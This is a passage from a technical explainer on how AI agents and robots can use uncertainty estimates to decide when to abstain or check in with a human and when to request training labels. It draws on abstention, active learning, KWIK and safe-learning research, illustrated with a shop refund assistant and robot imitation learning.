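| Coat in the wrong colour | 60%, 81%, 99% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.72 bits | 0.14 bits |

The watch ranks first under total uncertainty, the headphones under zero-one epistemic uncertainty, and the coat under log-loss epistemic uncertainty. The models all predict that the coat should be refunded, though with widely different confidence, so learning which model is right would not change what the assistant does.

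### When to abstain

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier proved that a system that may abstain should rank cases by total uncertainty, calculated with the same loss that will be used to judge its answers. In their setup, the system answers only its least uncertain case, then its two least uncertain, and so on until it answers everything. They calculate the average loss on the answered cases at each step, then average those results over all the steps to get the system's score, where lower is better.

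1. With *n* cases, the first case answered counts towards every step, so its weight is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The case in position *j* counts only from step *j* onwards, so its weight is 1/*j* + … + 1/*n*.
2. The weights therefore shrink from the first position to the last.
3. A weighted sum is smallest when the largest weights fall on the smallest losses. The system should therefore answer cases in order of expected loss, lowest first.
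4. The system's own estimate of its expected loss on a case is its total uncertainty.

For the three refund requests, the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. Ranking by total zero-one uncertainty means answering the coat request first, then the headphones, then the watch, which scores 0.31. Ranking by log-loss epistemic uncertainty reverses that order and scores 0.46, which is worse than the 0.40 expected from a random order. The watch ranks as safest on that measure because the models' predictions for it are similar, even though they are all close to 50%.

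The effect also appeared on real data, where random forests (ensembles of decision trees) classified woodland from map measurements and poker hands from the cards. When the researchers counted errors, total zero-one uncertainty scored 0.204 on woodland, compared with 0.234 for entropy and 0.276 for log-loss epistemic uncertainty. On poker hands the scores were 0.156, 0.171 and 0.224. Matching the loss mattered less for other losses. When the researchers used log loss on woodland, entropy scored 0.916 and a measure based on squared errors in the probabilities scored 0.915. Using total uncertainty therefore mattered more than matching the loss exactly, which sometimes made no difference.

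Checking in about what the manager wants removes the whole expected loss, but deferring a decision to the manager removes less if the manager may also be wrong. Suppose the assistant must decide whether to stock up on coats for a cold winter. An experienced manager may know the true odds of a cold winter but not whether this winter will be cold. The manager's expected loss is then the aleatoric part, which comes from chance, so deferring removes only the epistemic part, which comes from the assistant not knowing the odds.

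Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, connect these two cases mathematically. They call the avoidable part of the error the regret, meaning the system's expected loss minus the loss of the best possible predictor. Suppose a system should answer as many cases as it can while keeping both its average loss and its average regret below set limits. They proved that it should abstain whenever

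(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic

is above a threshold, for some λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ this ranks cases by total uncertainty, and at λ = 1 by epistemic uncertainty alone.

### Which cases to label

BALD, short for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement", is a common score for choosing which cases to label. For each case, it estimates how much the label would reduce the learner's uncertainty about which of its possible models is right. It equals the epistemic part of the uncertainty under log loss, also known as mutual information. The score is zero for the scratched watch and highest for the coat.

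Bickford Smith and colleagues showed that BALD can be a poor estimate of how much predictive uncertainty more data would remove, although researchers often interpret it as that amount. Suppose the shop starts selling a new product, and the assistant considers every refund rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The entropy of its prediction for the next request is 1 bit, and BALD is 0.28 bits. Unlimited data will remove none of that entropy if the true rate is 50%, but 0.92 bits if it is 99%. BALD averages the reduction over all the rates the assistant currently considers possible, so with little data it can be far from the actual reduction. In the study's simulations with very simple models, the error became small only as data accumulated.

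Yet BALD chose better labels than entropy, even in experiments where entropy more accurately forecast the long-run reduction. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because active learning acquires labels a few at a time. In their simulations, BALD was a better guide to how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters. They add that choosing labels for what they reveal about the predictions of interest, rather than the parameters, can work better still. A score can therefore be useful for choosing labels even if it doesn't accurately measure epistemic uncertainty.

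Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier compared log-loss, squared-error and zero-one versions of epistemic uncertainty as ways to choose labels. They used six sets of small images, covering handwritten digits, clothing and four kinds of medical image, including blood cells. They got varied predictions from a single small network through Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass. The network started with 100 to 1,000 labels, depending on the image set, and received the same number again in each of 50 rounds. The zero-one version reached a given accuracy with the fewest labels.

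Their explanation fits the value-of-information argument. The zero-one version is above zero only when the models disagree about which answer is best, so it doesn't choose cases like the coat for labeling. The log-loss version is also above zero when the models agree on the best answer but differ in how confident they are.

However, epistemic uncertainty on a case is only a proxy for the label value calculated earlier, which Paplhám and colleagues also treat as the ideal guide to choosing a single label. A rare product can have high epistemic uncertainty and still not be worth labeling.

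They tested this with images that several people had each labelled. They used the spread of those labels to approximate the true probabilities, then calculated the model's actual regret on each image and labelled the images where it was highest. Choosing images by a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would give the same selection. When the training images had one label each, this method did worse than random selection on six of seven image sets, which included plankton, trees and farm animals. It did better than random selection on a set of faces labelled by apparent age. On both kinds of data, choosing images by simple scores such as entropy generally worked better than this method. Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would therefore not be enough to make labelling efficient.

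### Recognising unfamiliar cases

A deployed agent also has to notice when a case is unlike anything in its training data. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mix of familiar pictures and pictures from other collections. They measured how often an unfamiliar picture got a higher epistemic uncertainty than a familiar one. This measure is called AUROC, and a score of 0.5 is chance while 1 is perfect. When the unfamiliar pictures came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, ensembles of five networks scored 0.860 with log-loss epistemic uncertainty and 0.762 with the zero-one version.

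The version that chose the best labels was the worst at spotting unfamiliar pictures. Both results arise because it is zero whenever the networks agree on the most likely class, which they can do even for a picture that belongs to none of the classes. The gap shrank to 0.845 against 0.808 when the researchers replaced the ensemble with a Laplace approximation, which estimates the spread of plausible networks around a single trained one. It almost disappeared, at 0.998 against 0.997, with a large pretrained network that recognised dishes of food.

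In theory, neither version is ideal. Paplhám and colleagues note that the best detector of unfamiliar inputs uses the ratio of how common an input is among unfamiliar cases to how common it is in training, which doesn't depend on the loss. For example, a refund request may have an obvious answer even if its format is unfamiliar, and an ordinary request could reasonably be either approved or denied. An agent that should ask about both unfamiliar and doubtful cases may therefore need a separate measure for each.

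### Evidence from language models

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested parts of this picture on five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The ten tasks included trivia, translation, arithmetic and summaries. They measured aleatoric uncertainty by how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differed in meaning. They measured epistemic uncertainty by how much more its answers differed from the other four models' answers than from each other. They added the two to get total uncertainty.

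For abstention, total uncertainty had the best score on all ten tasks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it scored 0.206, compared with 0.257 for the epistemic part and 0.304 for the aleatoric part (lower is better). Epistemic uncertainty alone did worse than aleatoric uncertainty on seven of the ten tasks. Epistemic uncertainty was most useful when a model gave the same wrong answer every time, because the other models often gave different ones. It was less reliable for summaries, where good answers can differ. These measures compare the meanings of answers and aren't derived from a chosen loss, so the study supports using total uncertainty but doesn't test whether the loss should match the decision.

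The choice among measures of total uncertainty can also make little difference. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) compares scores for deciding when Qwen3-4B, a small model, should abstain on multiple-choice science questions. Several scores based on the model's answer probabilities let it answer about 84% or 85% of the questions at an error rate of 7%. Three of these scores are mathematically identical in this setting, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. All of them measure one model's total uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same score would choose good training labels.

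For agents that can ask for clarification, two parts aren't enough. The doubt about which Smith order the manager meant, for example, counts as aleatoric for training but is easy to remove by asking. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, give this doubt its own term:

total = residual aleatoric + specification + epistemic.

Specification uncertainty is the expected reduction in loss from learning what the user meant. Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor that knew what the user meant. More training reduces epistemic uncertainty, and a clarifying question reduces specification uncertainty, but an agent can avoid residual uncertainty only by abstaining.

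Vashurin and colleagues tested which measure best identified questions that lacked necessary details. They used 1,000 pairs, each made up of a complete question and a damaged version of it, and 1,971 questions from AmbigQA, some of which are naturally ambiguous. With Google's Gemma E2B model, specification uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.78 on the damaged questions and 0.66 on AmbigQA, while BALD scored 0.60 and 0.54. Ordinary entropy scored 0.73 on the damaged questions, nearly as high as specification uncertainty, but was no better than chance on AmbigQA. An agent that decided when to ask for clarification with the score it uses to choose training labels would therefore miss many cases in which asking would help.

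None of these language-model studies chose training labels, so they don't show whether zero-one epistemic uncertainty would still need the fewest labels there.

### What this means for the four designs

The results are evidence against using one score for both decisions, even with a separate threshold for each. The refund requests show that the best order for abstaining can be the exact reverse of BALD's order for labelling, and a second threshold can't change the order. One score does less damage when the measures agree. On many of the image sets that Paplhám and colleagues studied, the cases with the highest total loss were also those with the highest regret, with a typical rank correlation of 0.95 when the training images had one label each. But that agreement weakened as the models improved and more of their remaining error became unavoidable. The agreement also concerns only the current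 model's errors, so it doesn't make regret a good guide to which cases to label.

A team can still compute two quantities from one set of beliefs. The three models in the refund example supply every number in the table, and an extra column takes almost no additional computation. Most of the computation goes into the ensemble itself, which a team that only wants abstention may not need. Using the benchmarks in the *probly* software library, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that a single ordinary network was highly competitive at abstaining on ImageNet but that ensembles clearly beat it at detecting unfamiliar images.

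A more serious doubt is whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates differ enough in practice. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 methods on up to 13 tasks. On ImageNet, they could split the uncertainty estimates of 12 methods into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and for all 12 the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78. They concluded that the two estimates capture much the same thing. If so, a system that uses one to choose training labels and the other to decide when to check in will mostly pick the same cases for both.

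Paplhám and colleagues dispute that reading, because the true quantities can be correlated too. Models often make avoidable mistakes on the same images that people find ambiguous, and on a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 human labels per image, the true quantities had a correlation of 0.87. Mucsányi and colleagues had already considered this and estimated the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet at no more than 0.45, but they based that figure partly on the models' own epistemic estimates. Paplhám and colleagues also found direct evidence that current methods separate the two quantities poorly. On two image sets where the true quantities clearly differed, they combined each method's two estimates using the best possible weights. For the typical method, the combination came only 4% closer to the ideal trade-off between loss and regret than the better single estimate on one set, and 9% closer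 on the other.

Every quantity computed from an ensemble depends on whether its models disagree by the right amount, and training settings chosen for other reasons affect how much they disagree. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that an ensemble can overstate aleatoric uncertainty while understating epistemic uncertainty. Temperature scaling can't correct both errors because it raises or lowers all the uncertainty together. JUCAL's method separately adjusts how confident each model is and how far the models spread around their average. In tests on ensembles of language models trained to classify text, five models adjusted this way could give better probabilities than 50 with ordinary temperature scaling. A shared set of beliefs may therefore need two corrections before both quantities computed from it are usable.

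Separate estimators avoid some of these problems. In the ImageNet benchmark, the best detector of altered images measured an image's distance from the training data. It was useless for predicting which ordinary images the network would get wrong, but the network's own probabilities predicted this well. The correlation between the two signals was only 0.15. However, the detector had been tuned on alterations of the same kinds and strength as those in the test, and its lead vanished when the researchers made the alterations slightly stronger.

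Most of the evidence for matching measures to decisions comes from small image and tabular datasets, and the results don't always hold for larger ones. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiments on CIFAR-10, the ranking of methods changed substantially on nine of the 13 tasks. They advise developers to test methods on the task and at the scale they will use them for before settling on a design.

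## When one rule for asking provably serves both purposes

In the scratched watch example, it was hard to use one score for both purposes because managers had decided such cases both ways, so a case could be doubtful without being worth labelling. That can't happen if the manager always applies one exact rule, and learning theorists have proved that a single rule for asking can then serve both training and use.

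### A cut-off on a line

Suppose the shop gives every returned item a damage score between 0 and 1, and the manager refunds everything above some cut-off. The assistant doesn't know the cut-off, but it has seen the manager refuse a refund at 0.3 and grant one at 0.7, so the cut-off must be between those two scores.

The cut-off lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so the assistant can safely refuse a request at 0.2 or grant one at 0.8, and it would learn nothing from a label on either. At 0.5 it could be wrong, and the manager's answer would halve the range where the cut-off might lie. The requests it could get wrong are therefore the same ones it can learn from. If it asks about every request in that range and no others, it makes no mistakes and never asks about something it could have worked out.

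The rule also requires few questions. If requests arrive at random and half of them score above the cut-off, the assistant asks about 18 of the first 10,000 on average. It asks about a new request only if that request is closer to the cut-off than every earlier request on the same side. The chance of this is about 2 in 100 for the hundredth request and about 2 in 1,000 for the thousandth. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of questions, which is roughly twice the natural logarithm of the number of requests.

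This works because every candidate cut-off gives a definite answer for every request, so aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Total uncertainty therefore equals epistemic uncertainty, and BALD equals ordinary entropy. Requests then rank in the same order for labelling and for abstaining, unlike the watch and the coat, where the two orders conflicted.

The cost of a mistake still matters, though. If every cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally likely, the assistant's best guess at 0.31 has only a 2.5% chance of being wrong. On a £30 item, that is an expected loss of 75p, less than the £2 it costs to ask. The assistant would probably also learn little from the answer, which would most likely just move the lower limit from 0.3 to 0.31. Asking everywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 suits a shop that wants no mistakes at all, but a shop that can tolerate a few cheap ones should ask less.

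### Wherever the remaining rules disagree

The same reasoning applies to more complicated rules. The assistant starts with every rule it considers possible and discards those that contradict an answer it has received. The cases on which the remaining rules disagree form the disagreement region. Inside this region, the assistant could be wrong, and any answer it receives eliminates at least one remaining rule. Outside it, the remaining rules all agree, so if the manager's rule is one of them, the assistant's answer is right and a label would eliminate nothing.

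In active learning this method is known as CAL, after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who published it in 1994. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives its principle as "never request a label that can be deduced from information already obtained". The selective-prediction version, the consistent selective strategy, answers only when all the surviving rules agree and otherwise abstains.

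El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, proved that choosing which labels to request and deciding when to abstain are closely related problems. An error-free selective classifier becomes an active learner if it requests a label whenever it abstains. If the classifier abstains on about 1/*m* of new cases after seeing *m*, the active learner makes roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m* requests over *m* cases, a total that grows only as fast as the logarithm of *m*. Because it can deduce the labels it didn't request, it learns as much as if it had requested all *m* labels, while needing exponentially fewer.

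The link also means a problem can be hard for both purposes. Suppose the manager refunds only orders from one faulty batch with consecutive order numbers, and nobody knows where the batch begins or whether it exists. After 1,000 refusals, a small batch could still lie in any gap between the refused numbers. Until the assistant finds an order the manager refunds, it can't deduce the answer for any new order, so it has to ask about each one.

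Theorists measure this difficulty with Hanneke's disagreement coefficient. The rules that differ from the true rule on at most a fraction *r* of cases disagree among themselves on some share of all cases. The coefficient is the largest value of that share divided by *r*, over the range of *r* considered. For damage scores, the cut-offs that misclassify at most 1% of requests disagree on 2% of requests, so the ratio is 2. If there is no faulty batch, the possible batches that contain at most 1% of orders together cover every order, so the ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as *r* shrinks.

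Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, extended the link to data that no available rule fits perfectly. Their classifier keeps every rule whose error on the labelled data is close to the lowest, and it answers only when they all agree. They proved that three conditions are equivalent: the abstention rate falls quickly, the saving in labels is exponential, and the disagreement coefficient grows at most very slowly as *r* shrinks.

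But this extension gives a weaker guarantee to someone relying on the system's answers. With high probability, the answers match those of the best rule in the class, which may be wrong. If that rule mishandles 5% of requests, the assistant can mishandle the same 5% without asking. The bound on the number of questions also includes a term proportional to the best rule's error rate, so the assistant might keep asking about roughly 5% of requests no matter how long it has been working.

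Checking that every surviving rule agrees is also hard when there are infinitely many. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv note that the check reduces to finding the best-fitting rule under one constraint, which is still difficult and in practice has to be approximated. Comparing the answers of an ensemble of models takes less computation. If five models all fit the labelled data and disagree about a request, the request is certainly in the disagreement region. It may also be in the region when all five agree, because a sixth model that fits equally well might answer differently.

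### Knowing what it knows

An agent's actions can affect which cases it meets next, so it can't assume that they arrive at random. KWIK learning doesn't need that assumption. Each "I don't know" both avoids a possible error and obtains a label. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning as follows.

1. The learner has a class of possible rules, and the true rule is in it.
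2. The environment chooses each case, in any order, and may react to what the learner has done.
3. The learner either predicts the answer or outputs "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it observes the answer, possibly with noise.
4. Every prediction must be within a set distance ε of the truth. One that is further off makes the whole run a failure.
5. The chance of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed limit.

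When the class is finite and answers are noise-free, a simple algorithm meets these conditions by predicting only when all the rules consistent with past answers agree. The answer that follows each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so with *N* rules the algorithm can output "I don't know" at most *N* − 1 times.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that has ten patrons. One of them, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether a fight will break out in a given group. There are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorised outcomes might need to see all of them. But there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the simple algorithm outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times, whatever groups turn up.

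Forbidding mistakes can make learning much slower. Suppose the shop grants a refund only if an item meets every condition on an unknown list, drawn from 20 possible conditions. A learner that may guess can answer "refuse" whenever it is unsure and make at most 21 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2), where n is the number of possible conditions. For n = 20, 2^(n/2) is 1,024.

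The guarantee also requires the true rule to be in the class. If it isn't, the limit on "I don't know" outputs still holds, but the predictions can be wrong. Suppose the manager refunds everything in December, and the assistant considers only damage cut-offs. It will refuse a December request with damage of 0.2 without asking, because every cut-off it hasn't ruled out gives that answer.

### The order in which cases arrive

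The damage-score assistant needed only 18 questions because requests arrived at random. An adversary could send a request at 0.5, then keep sending requests at the midpoint of whatever range was still uncertain. The assistant would have to ask about every one to be sure of making no mistakes. Distribution shift can therefore greatly increase the number of questions, but it can't cause an error if the assistant asks whenever it is uncertain and the manager's rule is in the class.

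*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, by Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), applies a similar rule to customer questions. A language model turns each question into a point in *d*-dimensional space. For each answer, the system finds the smallest convex shape containing all the questions an expert has answered that way. If a new question falls inside one of these shapes, the system gives the corresponding answer. Otherwise, it calls the expert and records the reply. The system is never wrong if the true region for each answer is convex and the expert is consistent.

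When questions arrive at random, the number of expert calls grows no faster than the *d*-th power of the logarithm of the number of questions. In one dimension, no method can do better in the worst case. In more dimensions, the number of questions the system needs before it can learn the shapes reliably grows exponentially with *d*. If that number is *e* to the power *d*, 20 dimensions would require about 485 million questions, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. Réveillard and colleagues therefore added a version with an adjustable threshold that guesses more often. It did better than the alternatives they tested on real question-answering data, but it is no longer guaranteed never to be wrong.

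*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a mixture of the two situations. Ordinary cases arrive at random, but an adversary can insert any number of unusual ones. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, and so does abstaining on an ordinary case, but abstaining on an inserted case does not. The learner sees the right answer after every case. If it knows how ordinary cases are distributed, it can keep the total of its wrong answers and its abstentions on ordinary cases to about *d*² log *T* over *T* cases. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for cut-offs.

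Their learner abstains in only part of the disagreement region. It abstains where its uncertainty is high, unless a mistake would teach it a lot, in which case it predicts and learns from any error. So even with a correct class and no noise, unusual cases can be a reason to separate learning from abstaining. The method suits an agent only if mistakes are tolerable and someone always reveals the right answer.

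### What noise does

If managers decide identical cases differently, the assistant can at best learn the probability of each decision. Li and colleagues calculate how many observations a KWIK learner needs to estimate the bias of a coin:

number of "I don't know" outputs = (1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ).

To estimate the chance of a refund for scratched watches to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the assistant would output "I don't know" 738 times. It would then predict "50%", which is accurate, and never ask about a scratched watch again, because by the KWIK definition it now knows the answer. But if it has to decide a customer's refund, it is still as unsure as it can be about what the manager would do.

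The algorithm in Zhu and Nowak's *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) uses separate tests for abstaining and for requesting a label. For each case with two possible answers, the learner finds the range of probabilities that the rules still fitting the data well give to one of the answers. It abstains if the whole range lies within a narrow band around 50%. It requests a label only if the range includes 50% and extends beyond that band. If the whole range is on one side of 50%, the best answer is settled and the learner needs no label.

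The earlier refund requests show the difference. This table uses the models' estimates in place of the range, and the band is 45% to 55%.

| Request | Range for the chance of a refund | Request a label in training? | Abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched watch | 50% | No | Yes |
| Opened headphones | 40% to 68% | Yes | No |
| Coat in the wrong colour | 60% to 99% | No | No |
| Gift card | 5% to 95% | Yes | No |

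No request can get a "yes" in both columns, because the algorithm never asks for a label where it would abstain. If training stopped now, it would guess on the gift card. The theorem allows this because, by the end of training, errors on such cases are rare enough to meet the accuracy target. A live assistant that is still learning should check in about both the gift card and the watch.

Separating the rules can help a lot. Telling a 51% chance from a 49% chance takes on the order of 10,000 labels, since the number grows as one over the square of the difference, yet it barely matters which answer is chosen at those odds. Zhu and Nowak's learner avoids requesting all those labels by abstaining, and the number it needs to come within ε of its accuracy target grows only as a power of the logarithm of 1/ε. They also proved that for any large enough labelling budget *B*, there are problems on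 which every learner that keeps requesting labels until it knows which side of 50% a case falls on has an avoidable error rate of at least about 1/*B*. With the same budget, their own learner can bring that rate as close to zero as required.

That result holds when the target is the accuracy of the best classifier that always answers and the penalty for abstaining is slightly lower than for a random guess. If the target were the best classifier that can abstain, active learning would no longer save labels. The learner would have to distinguish cases just inside the abstention band from cases just outside it, which again takes a number of labels that grows as 1/ε². So with few labels, active learning can teach an assistant to answer well, but not exactly when to refer a case to the manager.

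### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In Li and colleagues' example, an agent makes repeated trips through a network and resolves an "I don't know" about a link's price by using the link. An agent that guesses the unknown prices can keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover one that costs 12. The KWIK agent recognizes that it doesn't know one price on the cheaper route, provisionally assumes that price is zero, and tries the route. Experimenting is sensible when the worst outcome is an expensive trip, but it would be a bad way to find out which Harris to pay.

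*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that can't safely learn by trial and error. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes an action's probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Multiplying these probabilities across all steps gives the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. As the number of steps grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks should approach zero.

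They first proved that this is impossible in general. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and the agent can't use what it learns in one section to work out the safe action in another. The wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through all million steps without a catastrophe, while the mentor would be certain to do so.

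A guarantee therefore needs more assumptions. One is local generalisation, which means that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most some constant *L* times the distance between them. The impossible example satisfies this assumption, so a guarantee also requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. A finite VC dimension is sufficient if the environment can't concentrate too heavily on particular situations. With both assumptions, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has regret and a rate of asking that both approach zero.

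They left open whether an agent could also do its job well. An assistant that never pays anyone easily avoids catastrophe, but it doesn't make the payments it should. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) showed that an agent can do both. Their proof uses three reductions, each of which solves a harder problem using the solution to an easier one.

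1. Start with a standard learner that sees the right answer after every step. Show it the answer on only *k* of *T* steps, chosen at random. Its expected number of mistakes stays under control, at no more than *T*/*k* times its limit for *k* steps.
2. Add a test that makes the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. If a situation counts as familiar within a distance ε, each mistake adds a risk of at most *L* × ε. The total added risk is therefore at most *L* × ε × the number of mistakes.
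3. Compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same place. The agent can fall behind by reaching worse situations or by acting worse in the situations it reaches. The result from the second step limits both, and the total loss is at most *T* + 1 times the limit on added risk.

The final algorithm's total loss of reward compared with the mentor and its number of questions both grow sublinearly, that is, more slowly than the number of steps. The agent's average performance therefore approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often.

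### Two triggers in one algorithm

Although the same mentor teaches the agent and keeps it safe, the algorithm uses two separate rules for asking, so it is weaker support for sharing one rule than it first appears. At each step, the agent does the following.

1. It uses weights on the candidate policies to propose an action.
2. It searches its record of earlier requests for help. If no case within distance ε had the proposed action as the mentor's answer, it asks for help, does what the mentor would do, and adds the case to the record.
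3. If it finds such a case, it takes the proposed action.
4. In either situation, with a fixed probability of *k*/*T*, it also uses the mentor's answer for that step to reduce the weights of policies that would have chosen differently.

In the fourth step, a random draw decides whether the agent asks for a label, regardless of its uncertainty. The proof relies on the draw being independent of the situation, because the mistakes on the sampled steps then give an unbiased estimate of the mistakes on all steps. If the agent asked for labels only in unfamiliar situations, this argument would fail, and the proof would need a different way to estimate how good each policy is.

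In the second step, the assistant decides whether to check in by looking for a close precedent for the proposed action. Suppose it proposes to pay an invoice, but the manager told it to hold every similar invoice on record. It will ask, even though the situation is familiar, because it has no nearby precedent for paying. The weights help choose the proposed action but are not used in this test. Even if five policies were evenly split over an invoice, the assistant would pay without asking if it had a close enough precedent.

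The two kinds of answer are also mostly used separately. The mentor's answer to a request for help goes into the record of precedents, and it changes the weights only if the random draw also selects that step. An answer obtained for learning in a familiar situation changes the weights but doesn't go into the record. An engineer would probably want to use every answer for both purposes, but the guarantee doesn't require it. Of the four designs, the one with two separate estimators is closest to this arrangement.

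The 2024 algorithm has the same structure. Plaut and colleagues describe it as following a baseline strategy and asking for help when a situation is out of distribution. Their results show that adding a separate test for unfamiliar situations can make an ordinary learner safe, but not that the learner's own uncertainty is a good trigger for check-ins.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Plaut and colleagues' agent must start with a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Nobody can write down such a class for a language-model agent that handles email, payments and spreadsheets, and a class broad enough to be safe may be too broad to learn. Zhu and Nowak allow the class to be only approximately right. But an agent's worst failures are confident errors outside the class, such as the December refusal.

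**The manager's answers must contain little noise.** CAL and the simple KWIK algorithm discard a rule after a single contradiction, so one mistake by the manager can permanently eliminate the true rule. Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor who always gives the same answer in the same situation. Managers who have decided scratched-watch cases both ways violate that assumption unless the agent can observe what explains the difference.

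**The mentor must always be available and nearly always safe.** The theorems assume that the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act. They limit the number of questions, but they don't account for the mentor's time or cover what to do when the mentor can't answer. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee compares the agent only with the mentor. An agent whose mentor regularly pays the wrong suppliers can meet the guarantee by doing the same. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent if no nearly safe mentor exists.

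The agent must measure the distance to the nearest precedent perfectly, though it doesn't need to know how its situations are represented or the value of *L*. This is equivalent to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. The ensembles that Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier tested on CIFAR-100 pictures were far from perfect detectors. Distance also doesn't reflect the stakes, so the assistant would treat a £5 payment and a £40,000 payment alike if both were equally far from a precedent, unless the measure took the amount into account.

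The limit on questions rises steeply with the number of features needed to describe a situation. With *n* features, it grows in proportion to *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one feature, 530,000 for ten and 930,000 for 100. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. The shop's 10,000 old requests could serve that purpose if they resemble the requests the assistant will receive.

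## Robots that use one signal to learn and to hand over control

Robotics researchers have built and tested robots that use one signal to decide both when to hand over control and when to collect training data. When the robot hands over control, a person prevents a mistake on the current task and shows the robot what to do next time. Researchers call this interactive imitation learning.

Ordinary imitation learning trains a robot on a fixed set of human demonstrations. Suppose the shop buys a robot arm to pack watches, and a worker steers it by remote control through 50 examples. The worker never drops a watch, so the examples don't show how to recover a dropped one. If the arm later grips a watch slightly off-centre, a situation missing from its training, its next movement is likely to be worse, so small errors build up during a task.

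Interactive imitation learning fills these gaps by collecting corrections while the robot works.

1. The robot starts with a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action, trained on the demonstrations.
2. It attempts the task and computes an uncertainty signal at each step.
3. If the signal crosses a threshold, the robot stops and a human takes control.
4. The human steers for a while, and the system records what they do in each situation.
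5. The recording joins the training data, engineers retrain the robot, and the loop starts again.

The best-known version is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which dates from 2011 and gave its name to most of the methods below. In one variant, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot constantly and decides when to step in. That takes too much attention when one person supervises many robots, so in most later work the robot decides when the person should step in.

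During training, this loop uses one score and one threshold. Once the robot is in regular use, its developers can keep the trigger, change the threshold or replace the signal.

### Disagreement as a warning of mistakes

Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, built an early system of this kind for a simulated car. They ran the driving network 20 times on each camera image, switching off random parts of it each time. Their uncertainty score combined the spread of the 20 outputs with how abruptly the outputs changed from one moment to the next. When the score's total over a short window passed a threshold, a human driver took over.

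They tested the score for both purposes. As a warning, it predicted collisions, lane violations and driving onto the kerb better than the spread of the outputs alone. To choose training data, they used it to select recordings from an existing collection and added these to a small starter set. A car trained on this data succeeded on 68% of junction tests in the town where it had trained and 51% in a new town, compared with 52% and 34% when the same amount of data was chosen at random. Training on the whole collection gave 55% and 40%, perhaps because the recordings mixed different driving styles.

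Twelve people then drove to collect new data, for two hours in total under each of three methods.

| How the data was collected | Success, familiar town | Success, new town | Infraction rate while collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human takes over when the score is high | 74% | 61% | 13.8% |
| Control switches at random | 58% | 44% | 20.1% |
| Random noise added to the human's steering | 73% | 51% | 19.5% |

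The same score made data collection safer and the data more useful, though in the familiar town it barely beat the random noise. The score related differently to infractions depending on whether the car was turning left, turning right, going straight on or following the road, so each manoeuvre would need its own threshold to catch the same share of infractions.

### Familiar situations that are still risky

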